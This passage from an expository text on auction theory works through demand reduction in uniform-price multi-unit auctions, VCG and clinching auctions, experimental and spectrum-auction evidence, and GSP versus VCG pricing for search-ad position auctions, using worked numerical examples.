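A calculation for the two prints makes the reason plain. Suppose three buyers have values equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose they all follow a common rule $\beta(v)$ under which a higher value always means a higher bid. An efficient equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule would have to be of this kind. A buyer with value $v$ who bids as if the value were $z$ wins with probability $1-(1-z)^2$. The buyer comes first with probability $z^2$ and pays the higher of the two rival bids, and comes second with probability $2z(1-z)$ and pays the lower one. The average gain is

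$$v\big[1-(1-z)^2\big]-\int_0^z 2y\,\beta(y)\,dy-2(1-z)\int_0^z\beta(y)\,dy.$$

For the rule to be an equilibrium, this must be greatest at $z=v$. Setting the derivative to zero there gives

$$\beta(v)=v(1-v)+\int_0^v\beta(y)\,dy,$$

and the solution is $\beta(v)=2v+1-e^v$. But this rises only until $v$ reaches $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and then falls, which contradicts the assumption that higher values mean higher bids. A buyer with a value of 1 would bid about 0.28, the same as a buyer with a value of 0.35. So no such equilibrium exists.

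Bids start to fall at very high values because a buyer with such a value is almost sure to win a print and mainly wants to avoid coming first and paying more for it. Under the highest-losing-bid rule, first and second place cost the same, so that buyer can bid the full value without knowing anything about the other two buyers.

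## Identical items, several to a buyer

A seller has three identical delivery vans, and three companies are bidding. Company A values its first van at 10, a second at another 7 and a third at another 2. Company B values successive vans at 8, 4 and 1. Company C can use only one van, which it values at 6. The items are identical, as in the example of the two prints, but the highest losing bid is no longer the VCG price for every winner.

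If each company bids its true value for each successive van, the bids in order are 10, 8, 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1. A wins two vans and B wins one, for a total value of 25. The highest losing bid is C's 6, so in a uniform-price auction A pays 12 and B pays 6. VCG also charges B 6, but it charges A only 10. Without A, B would have won two vans and C one, worth 18 to them in total. With A, B wins one van, worth 8, and C wins none, so A pays the difference of 10.

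### What a second van costs

At the uniform price of 6, A gains $17-12=5$. If A instead bids for only one van, at 10, each company gets one van, the price falls to the highest losing bid, B's 4, and A gains $10-4=6$. The total value falls from 25 to 24, because a van worth 7 to A goes to C, which values it at 6.

This is *demand reduction*, which means bidding below value on later units to lower the price paid for the first ones. A turns down a second van worth 7 at a price of 6 because buying it would also raise the price of the first van from 4 to 6, bringing the added cost to 8. Under VCG the second van costs A 6, which is what C loses by not getting it, so A buys it.

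A has no such reason to shade its bid for the first van. That bid sets the price only if it is the highest losing bid, and then A has won nothing, so it doesn't care about the price.

Once A has cut back, B wins one van, and B's own losing bid of 4 sets the price it pays. If B withdraws that bid too, there are three bids for three vans and the price is zero. No company can then gain by changing its bids. To get a second van, A would have to outbid C and pay 6 each for two, which would cut its gain from 10 to 5. The same move would cut B's gain from 8 to zero. The bids are therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the seller receives nothing for the vans.

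This zero-revenue equilibrium is much more believable than the one in the sale of the prints, which depended on Cleo bidding 0 when an honest bid would have cost her nothing. Here every company bids honestly for its first van, and A and B lose money if they bid honestly for their second.

### The multi-unit Vickrey rule

The VCG payment for several units follows from the same reasoning as before. Let there be $k$ identical items, and write $c_1\ge c_2\ge\dots$ for all the bids that buyers other than $i$ make. If $i$ wins $m$ items, the others win with their top $k-m$ bids. Without $i$, their top $k$ bids would win. The difference is

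$$p_i=c_{k-m+1}+c_{k-m+2}+\dots+c_k.$$

A winner of $m$ units therefore pays the $m$ highest rejected bids of the other buyers, which are the bids the winner displaces. A displaces C's 6 and B's 4, while B displaces only C's 6.

A's own bids do not appear in the formula for A's payment. In effect, the other companies' bids set A's prices at 4 for the first van, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. A should keep buying as long as the next van is worth more to it than the price, and it wins exactly those vans by bidding honestly.

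None of the displaced bids can exceed the highest losing bid, so VCG never collects more than the uniform-price auction from the same bids. With honest bids, the seller of the vans gets 16 under VCG and 18 under the uniform price. But only VCG gives the companies a reason to bid honestly. Under the uniform price, the seller gets 12 if A cuts back and nothing if B does too.

The simple rule requires each buyer to value each additional unit no more than the one before, as List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) point out in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*. A company that wants two vans or none cannot express that through separate bids ranked from highest to lowest, although the general pivot payment still applies.

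Vickrey used this rule in his 1961 scheme for a public marketing agency. The market would have cleared at 4 if A had bought only one van, and it clears at 6 when A buys two, so the agency would charge A 4 for the first van and 6 for the second. List and Lucking-Reiley write that Vickrey did not solve the problem of buyers who want several units and that Clarke and Groves later supplied the principles. This seems a little unfair, because Vickrey refers back to his agency when he discusses such buyers. He had worked out the payments but thought a seller would object to the lost revenue.

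Vickrey warned against charging a uniform price when buyers want several items each. He argued that such a buyer can't be treated as two separate buyers, because "combining the two buyers into one introduces a built-in collusion". He considered having each bidder name one quantity and one price, with every winner paying the first unsuccessful bidder's price. Bidders could then safely name the average value of their quantity. But they would have to guess the final price to know what quantity to ask for, and the bids wouldn't contain enough information to find the efficient allocation.

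### How the US Treasury came to use a uniform price

Many economists overlooked that warning. Milton Friedman had proposed in 1960 that the US Treasury sell its debt at a uniform price. In 1992 the Treasury and two other agencies wrote that a uniform price would let bids "reflect the true nature of investor preferences". The Treasury began experimenting with the format that September, and since November 1998 it has sold all its marketable securities that way.

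In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014), Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues trace part of the Treasury's reasoning to a mistaken analogy. Under some conditions, a second-price auction for a single item earns more than one where the winner pays their own bid, and the Treasury apparently extended this to the sale of many units. But the Treasury's five largest bidders typically buy nearly half of an issue, so each has to consider its own effect on the price.

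Governments sell public debt more often through a *pay-as-bid auction*, in which winners pay their own bids, than at a uniform price. In a survey of 48 countries that Ausubel and colleagues cite, 24 used pay-as-bid, 9 used a uniform price, and 9 used both. The US Treasury uses a uniform price but sets it at the last accepted bid instead of the first rejected one, which gives even buyers of a single unit some reason to bid less than the unit is worth to them.

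### When a uniform price can still be efficient

Ausubel and colleagues prove that the problem with the vans is nearly universal. Their main theorem concerns a good that the seller can divide into shares of any size. Each bidder values every unit equally up to a capacity, a fraction $\lambda$ of the supply, and wants nothing beyond that. With independent private values, the uniform-price auction has an efficient equilibrium only if every bidder has the same capacity and $1/\lambda$ is a whole number.

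To see why the whole number matters, suppose every bidder has a capacity of 0.4 and bids honestly. The two with the highest values take 0.8 of the supply, and the third gets the remaining 0.2. The third bidder's unfilled demand sets the price it pays for that 0.2, so it would do better to bid less for everything beyond 0.2. But efficiency requires each bidder to make the same bid for all its units, since it values them equally and a lower bid on some of them could lose to a rival with a lower value. If the capacity is one third, three bidders take the whole supply and the fourth sets the price without winning anything, so no bidder has a reason to bid below its value.

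The sale of $k$ items to buyers who want one each resembles the case $\lambda=1/k$, which explains why it avoids the problem. Treasury auctions have the problem because the Treasury caps a bidder's net position at 35 percent of an issue, and $1/0.35$, about 2.86, is not a whole number. Treasury bidders also differ in size, which alone would rule out an efficient equilibrium.

Even when an efficient equilibrium exists, bidders may end up in another one. Suppose two bidders compete for two units, and each values both units at the same amount $v$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. Each can take the whole supply, so this case passes the test, and honest bidding is an equilibrium. But suppose your rival bids honestly for one unit and zero for the other. You bid honestly for your first unit and $b$ for your second, and you consider raising $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$.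 With probability $\varepsilon/100$ this wins you the second unit and gains you $v-b$. With probability $(100-b)/100$ it only makes you pay $\varepsilon$ more for the first. The net effect is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{100}\big[(v-b)-(100-b)\big]=\frac{\varepsilon}{100}(v-100),$$

which is negative for every value below 100. So your best second bid is zero, whatever your value is. Both bidders reason this way, each gets one unit, and the seller earns nothing. The average total value is 100, compared with 133 if both units go to the bidder who values them more.

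The next table gives the seller's average revenue in this example and in two others where the bidders' values have different ranges. Ausubel and colleagues calculated the figures.

| Range of each bidder's value | Pay-as-bid | Uniform price, zero-price equilibrium | Uniform price, honest equilibrium | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 and 0–100 | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 0–66.7 and 0–133.3 | 61.2 | 0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
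| 0–80 and 40–80 | 62.0 | 0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

Ignoring the zero-price equilibrium, pay-as-bid earns more than the uniform price in the second row and less in the third. Ausubel and colleagues prove that the two formats have no general ranking by revenue or efficiency. If the second unit in the first example is worth even slightly less than the first, honest bidding is no longer an equilibrium under the uniform price. The only symmetric equilibrium left in which higher values mean higher bids is the one with zero revenue.

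They get a definite ranking under stronger assumptions. Suppose $n$ identical bidders each value the $q$th unit at $v-\rho q$, so that $\rho$ measures how quickly the value of extra units falls, and suppose the supply is uncertain. In the equilibrium with straight-line bids, each bidder under the uniform price bids

$$b(q)=v-\frac{n-1}{n-2}\,\rho q .$$

Bids fall twice as fast as values for each additional unit when there are three bidders, but only an eighth faster when there are ten. On average, pay-as-bid pricing earns the seller the most revenue, followed by VCG and then uniform pricing.

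VCG earns more than the uniform price here, even though it gives bidders discounts to make them bid honestly, because shading under the uniform price lowers payments by more than those discounts do. If every bidder bid honestly and paid the market-clearing price, each would pay $q(v-\rho q)$ for $q$ units. VCG collects $\rho q^2/(2(n-1))$ less than this per bidder. Under the uniform price, shading lowers each bidder's payment by $\rho q^2/(n-2)$, which is more than twice as much.

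This ranking assumes a fixed number of bidders. The uniform price leaves bidders with more profit and so attracts more of them. Ausubel and colleagues show that this can reverse the ranking.

### An ascending auction with VCG payments

Ausubel writes in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (2004) that the multi-unit Vickrey rule is hard to explain to bidders and that hardly anyone recommends it for practical use. He designed an open auction with the same result. The auctioneer raises the price steadily, and each bidder says how many units they want at that price. Whenever a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are left, that bidder is certain to win the difference. The bidder has *clinched* those units and buys them immediately at the current price.

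For the vans, with honest bidding, the auction goes as follows.

| Price | A wants | B wants | C wants | Vans sold at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | One to A |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | One to A, one to B |

At a price of 4, B stops bidding for a second van. B and C now want only two of the three vans between them, so A clinches one at 4. At 6, C drops out, so A clinches a second van and B clinches one, each at 6. A pays 10 in total and B pays 6, the same as under VCG.

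A no longer gains from demand reduction, because it has already bought its first van for 4 when it decides whether to keep bidding for a second. It gains 6 if it stops there, but 7 in all if it continues, because it gets a second van worth 7 for 6.

Bidders also reveal less than in a sealed-bid auction. Nobody learns that A valued its first van at 10, only that A was still bidding at 6. Ausubel gives the example of a government that sells a license worth \$1 billion to the winner for \$100 million, because that was the second-highest bid. Sealed bids would make the gap public, which would embarrass the government and weaken the winner's position in bargaining with equipment suppliers.

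In theory, the ascending version encourages honest bidding slightly less strongly than the sealed-bid version, where honesty is a dominant strategy. Rivals in an ascending auction can react to what they see, and if they react strangely enough, honest bidding may not be best. Ausubel shows that honest bidding is still an equilibrium, and that under fairly mild assumptions it is the only outcome that survives repeated removal of strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

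### Do people actually hold back?

Working out the best amount of demand reduction takes some skill, so real bidders may not manage it. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, tested this with one human bidder at a time. Two units were for sale. Each subject valued both units equally and faced three or five computer bidders, each programmed to bid its value for one unit. Values ranged from zero to \$7.50. Under the uniform price, the best plan was to bid honestly for the first unit and zero for the second. With three rivals, honest bidding on both units cost a subject about a third of the best possible earnings.

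In the sealed-bid version, 61 percent of second-unit bids were more than five cents below value, compared with 12 percent of first-unit bids. But only 8 of the 44 subjects came close to the best plan, and 15 regularly bid above value on the first unit, despite a warning in the instructions. Subjects did much better in an ascending uniform-price auction where they could see rivals drop out. Their second-unit bids affected the price 11 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under sealed bids.

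Seeing rivals drop out makes the decision easier. Suppose values run up to 100, yours is 90, and a rival drops out at 50, leaving only one other. If you give up your second unit now, you get one unit at 50 and gain 40 for certain. If you continue, you gain 40 on average when the last rival drops out before 90, and nothing otherwise. In the sealed-bid auction, you would have to weigh this before seeing any bids.

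List and Lucking-Reiley ran their test at a sports card show in Orlando in 1998. In each of 164 sealed-bid auctions, two visitors or two dealers competed for two identical cards. Half the auctions used the uniform price and half used the multi-unit Vickrey rule. For cards with a book value of about \$70, second-unit bids were roughly \$12 lower under the uniform price. For \$3 cards the difference was too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because bidding strategically wasn't worth the effort. Across all the auctions, the bidders won one card each 65 percent of the time under the uniform price and 42 percent under the Vickrey rule.

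The experimenters didn't know what the cards were worth to the bidders, so they couldn't say how many of those split results were inefficient. They also found that first-unit bids for the \$70 cards were more than \$10 higher under the uniform price, which no theory they knew of predicted. These higher bids offset the lower second-unit bids and left no significant difference in revenue. The gap in second-unit bids may therefore not be a pure measure of demand reduction.

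Auctions with two bidders favor demand reduction most. Ausubel and colleagues report that when Engelbrecht-Wiggans, List and Reiley extended the card auctions to larger groups in *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders*, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

*Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions* (Engelmann and Grimm, 2007) reports the broadest comparison. Pairs of students competed for two units. Each student valued both units equally, at between 0 and 100 each. Each pair stayed together for ten auctions, and each format had nine or ten pairs. The table gives the total value achieved as a percentage of the highest possible total.

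| Format | All ten auctions | Last five |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending with clinching | 95.6 | 99.6 |
| Pay-as-bid | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| VCG, sealed bids | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Uniform price, sealed bids | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Uniform price, ascending | 87.6 | 86.6 |

Bidders reduced their demand completely, bidding zero for a second unit, 33 times in the ascending uniform-price auction but only 9 times in the sealed one, where a single student made all 9 bids. In an open auction, a bidder can drop one unit at the start and hope that the other does the same. Some pairs tried this in the clinching auction, but it wasn't profitable there and they soon stopped, which is largely why efficiency rose so much in the last five auctions.

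Engelmann and Grimm found that revenue seemed to depend much more on whether bidding was open or sealed than on the pricing rule. This may explain why Kagel and Levin's clinching auction removed demand reduction but earned less than the sealed uniform-price auction, when theory predicted it would earn more. The clinching auction was open, and people tend to overbid when bids are sealed. List and Lucking-Reiley compared two sealed formats and found no difference in revenue.

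### Bidding without knowing the rivals

The students in the sealed uniform-price auctions mostly bid between zero and full value for the second unit, which fits neither of the two obvious equilibria. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) offer an explanation in *Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions under Limited Information*. In equilibrium, bidders know how their rivals' bids are distributed, which is unlikely in a new market or just after a shock. They cite evidence that bids in a British electricity market took three to four years after deregulation to settle into equilibrium. In their model, a bidder knows nothing about the rivals' bids and tries to limit the largest possible loss from guessing wrong.

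With two units for sale, the first rejected bid as the price and an honest bid for the first unit, one can work out the second bid directly. Suppose the second unit is worth $v_2$ to you and you bid $b$ for it. You might win one unit at a price of $b$ and learn that, without your second bid, the price would have been zero. In that case you have lost $b$. Or a rival's best bid might be just above $b$, so that a slightly higher bid would have won you the second unit at almost the same price. Then you have missed a gain of $v_2-b$. The larger of these two losses is smallest when they are equal, which gives

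$$b=\frac{v_2}{2}.$$

A cautious bidder therefore lowers her bids, but not to zero. Kasberger and Woodward claim only that their model fits the laboratory data better qualitatively, and other explanations are possible, including confusion. If they are right, a seller who fears the zero-price equilibrium has a reason to publish less about past bids. But they also find that when bidders are alike and competition is strong, revenue is higher if the bidders know this about each other.

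### Demand reduction in spectrum auctions

Governments usually sell radio spectrum in ascending auctions of many licenses at once. Similar licenses tend to sell at similar prices, so a bidder who wants several licenses faces much the same choice as A. These auctions aren't strictly uniform-price auctions, though, and Ausubel and colleagues call the analogy to them crude.

The clearest case is a German auction in October 1999, in which four mobile phone companies competed for ten nearly identical blocks of spectrum. As Ausubel recounts, Mannesmann opened by bidding 36.36 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 40 million on blocks 6 to 10. New bids had to be at least 10 percent higher than the old ones, so the lowest bid that could beat Mannesmann on blocks 1 to 5 was almost exactly 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million on those blocks and did not bid on the others. Nobody bid again,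 and the two companies had five blocks each after two rounds.

One could call this tacit collusion instead of demand reduction, because the opening bids look like an offer to split the market. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since each company was better off with five blocks at a low price than competing for all ten, and neither needed an agreement to see that.

Bidders don't always see that asking for fewer items can save them money. In the German auction of third-generation licenses in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding by going from three blocks to two. According to Ausubel and colleagues, it kept bidding on three for about 40 more rounds, then bought two anyway and paid about \$2 billion extra. Three months later, Austria held an auction with nearly the same rules and mostly the same companies. All but one of the bidders reduced their demand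 at the first opportunity, and the auction ended after 14 rounds at prices 15 percent above the starting level.

### Does VCG favor large buyers?

A pays an average of 5 per van under VCG, while B pays 6 for an identical one. Vickrey objected in 1961 that his own scheme discriminated in favor of larger firms and gave firms a reason to merge.

The van example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose B and C merge and their uses for the vans don't change, so the new company values successive vans at 8, 6, 4 and 1. In the efficient allocation, A still gets two vans and the merged company gets the one that B got before. But C's bid of 6 no longer comes from a rival. The highest rejected bid from anyone else is A's 2, so the merged company pays 2 for the van that cost B 6. The seller's revenue falls from 16 to 12.

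One defense of VCG is that A's lower average price leads A to buy the efficient number of vans. If the seller charges A 6 for both, A will take one and leave the other to C, which values it less. A uniform price doesn't remove the reward for merging either. If A bid honestly, the merged company could lower the price to 2 for everyone by not bidding for a second van. The seller would then earn 6, half of its revenue under VCG after the same merger.

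Small buyers do better under the uniform price, however. When A holds back, C gets a van it would not have won under VCG, and B pays less. Ausubel and colleagues, who proved that uniform pricing is inefficient, think this may be the decisive argument for it in some spectrum and electricity markets, because room for small companies now can mean more competition later. They note that the share of Treasury securities going to the five largest bidders fell by 10 percentage points in auctions that switched to a uniform price. But those auctions had previously been pay-as-bid, which favors large bidders for a different reason: they are better at guessing the clearing price. We can therefore infer little from the figures about how small bidders would do under VCG.

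## Advertising slots that draw different numbers of clicks

An airline, a hotel and a surf school want to advertise beside the results of a web search for "Hawaii". The page has two slots. The top slot gets 200 clicks an hour, and the lower slot gets 100. A click is worth \$10 to the airline, \$4 to the hotel and \$2 to the surf school. As with the two prints, each advertiser can use only one slot, but now the winners care which one they get. The efficient allocation puts the airline on top and the hotel below it, for a total value of \$2,400 an hour.

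The numbers come from Edelman and colleagues. They and Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, independently developed the standard model of these auctions. Slot $s$ draws $x_s$ clicks, with $x_1>x_2>\dots>x_S$, and an advertiser who values a click at $v$ and pays $p$ per click gains $x_s(v-p)$. The number of clicks depends only on the slot, and the value of a click depends only on the advertiser, so a single bid per click can describe what every slot is worth to an advertiser.

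In practice, some ads attract more clicks than others wherever they appear. Edelman and colleagues show that the analysis changes little if an ad's clicks in any slot equal the slot's clicks times a constant factor for that ad, and the seller ranks advertisers by bid times that factor. It would change considerably if particular ads did unusually well in particular slots.

### Honest bids under three price rules

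If all three advertisers bid their values, the hourly payments are as follows.

| Price rule | Airline pays | Hotel pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | \$800 | \$200 | \$1,000 |
| VCG | \$600 | \$200 | \$800 |
| Highest losing bid for every click | \$400 | \$200 | \$600 |

Under GSP, the airline pays the hotel's bid of \$4 for each of its 200 clicks, and the hotel pays the surf school's bid of \$2 for each of its 100. Under VCG, the airline pays for the harm it does to the other two. Without the airline, the hotel would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth \$400 to it, and the surf school would get the lower slot, worth \$200. The hotel displaces only the surf school, so it pays \$200.

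VCG in effect charges the airline \$2 each for its first 100 clicks and \$4 each for the next 100, much as it charged company A 4 for its first van and 6 for its second. GSP charges \$4 for all 200. With more slots, the VCG payment for slot $s$ is the sum mentioned earlier, with one term for each step down the page:

$$\sum_{t=s+1}^{S+1} b_t\,(x_{t-1}-x_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the $t$th highest bid and $x_{S+1}=0$.

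The single price worked for the prints but fails here. At \$2 a click, the hotel gains \$200 an hour in the lower slot and would gain \$400 in the top one. It can get the top slot by bidding \$11 and would still pay only \$2 a click, because the surf school's losing bid sets the price. The airline would then want to bid \$12. As long as the price is below \$4, whichever of the two is in the lower slot gains by outbidding the other, and neither pays its own bid. VCG prevents this by charging \$4 for each extra click in the top slot, which is what that click is worth to the hotel.

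Under GSP, the honest bids happen to be a Nash equilibrium. The airline gains \$1,200 an hour in the top slot and would gain only \$800 an hour if it dropped to the lower slot at \$2 a click. The hotel would have to pay \$10 a click to move up, and the surf school would have to pay \$4 a click to get onto the page. Each price is more than a click is worth to that bidder.

But with 199 clicks in the lower slot, as in the earlier example, the airline would do better by bidding less than the hotel. At 150 clicks it gains \$1,200 in either slot, and above that it does better in the lower one. An advertiser using GSP therefore can't decide whether to bid honestly without knowing how many clicks each slot draws and what the others are bidding.

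### Equilibria without envy

GSP has many Nash equilibria even in this small example, partly because the price of a slot depends on whether an advertiser moves up or down to it. An advertiser moving down only has to beat the bid below its new slot, so it pays the same price as the slot's current holder. An advertiser moving up has to beat the holder's own bid, so it pays that bid, which can be much higher.

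Suppose the airline bids \$10, the hotel \$2.50 and the surf school \$2. The hotel gains \$200 an hour. It would gain \$300 in the top slot at the \$2.50 the airline pays, but it would have to bid more than \$10 to get that slot. No one can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The seller receives \$700, which is less than under VCG.

Edelman and colleagues doubt that such bids would last. The hotel pays the surf school's bid, so raising its own bid costs it nothing and makes the airline pay more. The worst the airline can do in return is bid just under the hotel, which swaps their places. The hotel would be better off after the swap, so it has good reason to raise its bid. Bids should therefore settle only where no advertiser wants to trade places with the one just above.

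This is the idea behind a *locally envy-free equilibrium*, a GSP equilibrium in which no advertiser would rather have the slot just above at the price its holder pays. Varian calls the same thing a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Write $v_s$ for the value of a click to the advertiser in slot $s$, and $p_s$ for the price per click. That advertiser must not want to move down:

$$(v_s-p_s)x_s\;\ge\;(v_s-p_{s+1})x_{s+1}.$$

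The advertiser just below must not envy the one in slot $s$:

$$(v_{s+1}-p_{s+1})x_{s+1}\;\ge\;(v_{s+1}-p_s)x_s.$$

Rearranging both and putting them together gives

$$v_s(x_s-x_{s+1})\;\ge\;p_sx_s-p_{s+1}x_{s+1}\;\ge\;v_{s+1}(x_s-x_{s+1}).$$

The middle expression is the extra cost of having slot $s$ instead of slot $s+1$. Dividing it by the number of extra clicks gives a price per extra click, which must lie between the values of the two neighbouring advertisers. Therefore $v_s\ge v_{s+1}$, so every locally envy-free equilibrium is efficient. The price per extra click also rises as one moves up the page. An advertiser who doesn't want to move up one slot therefore won't want to move up further, so it is enough to compare neighbouring slots.

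In the Hawaii example, the surf school envies the hotel unless the lower slot costs at least \$2 a click. If it costs exactly \$2, the airline must pay between \$600 and \$1,200 in total, or \$3 to \$6 a click.

### The lowest prices are the VCG prices

To find the lowest prices that satisfy the inequalities, set the right-hand inequality to an equality for every slot and start from the bottom, where $x_{S+1}=0$. The last slot costs $p_Sx_S=v_{S+1}x_S$. The slot above it costs that amount plus $v_S(x_{S-1}-x_S)$, and so on up the page. In general,

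$$p_sx_s=\sum_{t=s+1}^{S+1} v_t\,(x_{t-1}-x_t).$$

This is the VCG payment when everyone bids honestly. So in the locally envy-free equilibrium with the lowest revenue, GSP gives every advertiser the same slot at the same price as VCG. In any other such equilibrium, the seller receives at least as much. As with the prints, VCG charges the lowest market-clearing prices.

The bids that produce these prices are not honest. Since $p_{s-1}$ is the bid of the advertiser in slot $s$, each advertiser below the top bids

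$$b_s=\Big(1-\frac{x_s}{x_{s-1}}\Big)v_s+\frac{x_s}{x_{s-1}}\,b_{s+1},$$

which is a weighted average of its own value and the next bid down. The surf school gets no clicks, so all the weight falls on its own value and it bids \$2. The hotel's slot draws half as many clicks as the airline's, so the hotel bids halfway between \$4 and \$2, which is \$3. The airline can bid anything above \$3. It pays \$600, as under VCG, and the hotel is exactly indifferent between the two slots, because it would gain \$200 an hour in either.

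The two auctions thus produce the same prices from different bids. The airline pays \$600 under VCG when the hotel bids \$4, and under GSP when the hotel bids \$3. A seller who switched from GSP to VCG would earn less until the advertisers raised their bids.

How much the other equilibria differ from VCG depends on whether advertisers ever bid more than a click is worth to them. If they never do, the seller receives between \$800 and \$1,000 in a locally envy-free equilibrium, with the honest bids producing \$1,000. If advertisers sometimes bid above their value, the surf school could bid \$4 and the hotel \$7, and the seller would receive \$1,800.

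### As the slots become alike

The next table shows the range of the hotel's bids in locally envy-free equilibria where nobody bids above value, for different numbers of clicks in the lower slot. Everything else stays the same. The hotel's bid is also the airline's price per click.

| Clicks in the lower slot | Hotel's lowest bid | Hotel's highest bid | Airline's VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$4.00 | \$4.00 | \$800 |
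| 100 | \$3.00 | \$4.00 | \$600 |
| 150 | \$2.50 | \$4.00 | \$500 |
| 175 | \$2.25 | \$3.00 | \$450 |
| 199 | \$2.01 | \$2.04 | \$402 |
| 200 | \$2.00 | \$2.00 | \$400 |

In the first row, only one slot is worth having, so this is an ordinary second-price auction. In the last row, the slots are identical, and both winners pay the highest losing bid. From the first row to the last, the range of possible prices widens and then narrows to a single price. The choice of equilibrium therefore matters most when the slots clearly differ but the lower one is still worth having.

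With identical slots, an equilibrium required the two middle bids to be equal and the tie to be broken the right way. If the slots differ at all in clicks, the hotel's equilibrium bid stays above the surf school's, but at 199 clicks it must fall within a three-cent range.

More clicks in the lower slot can leave the seller's revenue unchanged or even reduce it. Under VCG, the hotel pays \$2 for each click in that slot, while the airline pays less as the slot improves, because the hotel loses less by being in second place. In this example the two effects cancel out, so the seller always receives \$800. If the surf school valued a click at \$1, the seller would receive \$800 with no clicks in the lower slot and only \$400 with 200. Gomes and Sweeney find conditions under which more clicks also reduce revenue in GSP when advertisers don't know each other's values, but they find that this doesn't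 happen if the seller sets the best possible minimum bid.

### An auction with a rising price

Edelman and colleagues use a *generalized English auction* to propose an explanation for how the hotel would come to bid \$3. A clock shows a price per click that rises from zero. Each advertiser can drop out at any time, and its bid is the price at which it does. When only one advertiser is left, the seller assigns the slots and sets the prices by the GSP rules.

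The surf school drops out at \$2, since it would lose money by paying more. That guarantees the hotel at least the lower slot at \$2 a click, for a gain of \$200 an hour. If the hotel stays and the airline drops out at a price of $p$, the hotel gets the top slot and gains $200(4-p)$. This is more than \$200 until the price reaches \$3, so the hotel drops out there. By the same reasoning, the airline would have stayed until \$6, so it gets the top slot at \$3 a click.

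In general, suppose $i$ advertisers are left and the last one to leave did so at $b_{i+1}$. An advertiser with value $v$ should drop out at

$$p=v-\frac{x_i}{x_{i-1}}\,(v-b_{i+1}),$$

where it is indifferent between taking slot $i$ now and getting slot $i-1$ at the current price. This is the weighted average from the previous section of the argument, so the auction produces the lowest-revenue bids and the VCG payments. Edelman and colleagues prove that it is the only equilibrium in which an advertiser's drop-out price changes continuously with its value.

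The advertisers don't need to know each other's values, or even how those values are distributed. Each can work out its drop-out price from its own value, the click counts and the last price at which someone left. The hotel wouldn't regret its choice if it learned afterwards what a click was worth to the airline.

Still, the strategy is only best if the others follow it too, whereas honest bidding under VCG is best whatever the rivals do. Suppose there are three slots with 300, 200 and 100 clicks, and the first of four advertisers drops out at \$2 per click. Under the formula, an advertiser with a value of \$4 per click leaves at \$3, taking the last slot and gaining \$200. If its two remaining rivals were about to leave at \$3.05 and \$3.10, it would do better to stay, take the top slot at \$3.10 and gain \$270. In equilibrium this doesn't happen, because the remaining rivals have higher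 values and stay longer.

Search companies don't run clock auctions; Edelman and colleagues use theirs to model how bids might settle. In their model, an advertiser who drops out can't return. In a real search auction, the hotel could raise its bid for "Hawaii" at any time, even just to make the airline pay more.

### Would advertisers settle on the lowest prices?

Varian gives a different reason to expect the low bids. Suppose the hotel wants to bid as much as it can without risking a loss if it accidentally outbids the airline. In the worst case, it would barely outbid the airline and pay its own bid for the top slot. If it bid \$3, it would still gain the \$200 it gains now, so \$3 is the highest safe bid.

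Varian also considers a more aggressive bidder, who wants to raise the airline's costs as far as possible without pushing it into the lower slot. The airline would accept a price of up to \$6 to keep the higher slot, so the hotel could bid just under that. Varian finds the cautious reasoning more convincing. He is probably right about a hotel that doesn't care about the airline's costs, since the aggressive bid exceeds the hotel's value and gains it nothing. But the two companies might also compete outside the auction, and bids between \$3 and \$4 would hurt the airline without the hotel risking a price above its value.

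Caragiannis and colleagues object that all these reasons for expecting envy-free bids are informal. A formal principle that would justify expecting them is hard to find. Borgers, Cox and colleagues (2007), in *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions*, find that the auction has many Nash equilibria, and that ruling out weakly dominated bids, such as those above value, does not in general leave only one. The Hawaii example shows this too, because the hotel can bid \$2.50, \$3 or \$4 in equilibrium without exceeding its value.

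The other assumption is that advertisers know each other's values. Varian defends it as a reasonable first approximation because Google reported clicks hour by hour, so an advertiser could try different bids for a few days and see how many clicks each one brought. He also found, in a sample of 2,425 Google auctions with at least five ads each, that he had to adjust the measures of ad quality by an average of 5.8 percent to make the prices satisfy the envy-free inequalities.

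That is fairly good evidence that the inequalities describe the market, but weaker evidence that GSP and VCG charge the same prices, because the inequalities allow a range of prices and VCG prices are the lowest in that range.

### When advertisers do not know each other's values

If advertisers have to bid once without knowing each other's values, the result depends on how different the slots are. Take three advertisers whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the lower slot draw a fraction $c$ of the clicks in the top slot. As with the prints, suppose that everyone follows a common rule $\beta(v)$ under which higher values mean higher bids. An advertiser with value $v$ who bids as if it were $z$ gains, on average and per click in the top slot,

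$$v\big[z^2+2cz(1-z)\big]-\int_0^z 2y\,\beta(y)\,dy-2c(1-z)\int_0^z\beta(y)\,dy.$$

For this to be greatest at $z=v$, the rule has to satisfy

$$\big[c+(1-c)v\big]\beta'(v)=c+(2-4c)v+(2c-1)\beta(v),$$

with $\beta(0)=0$. If the lower slot draws half as many clicks, as in the Hawaii example, the solution is $\beta(v)=\ln(1+v)$. It rises throughout, so it is an efficient equilibrium.

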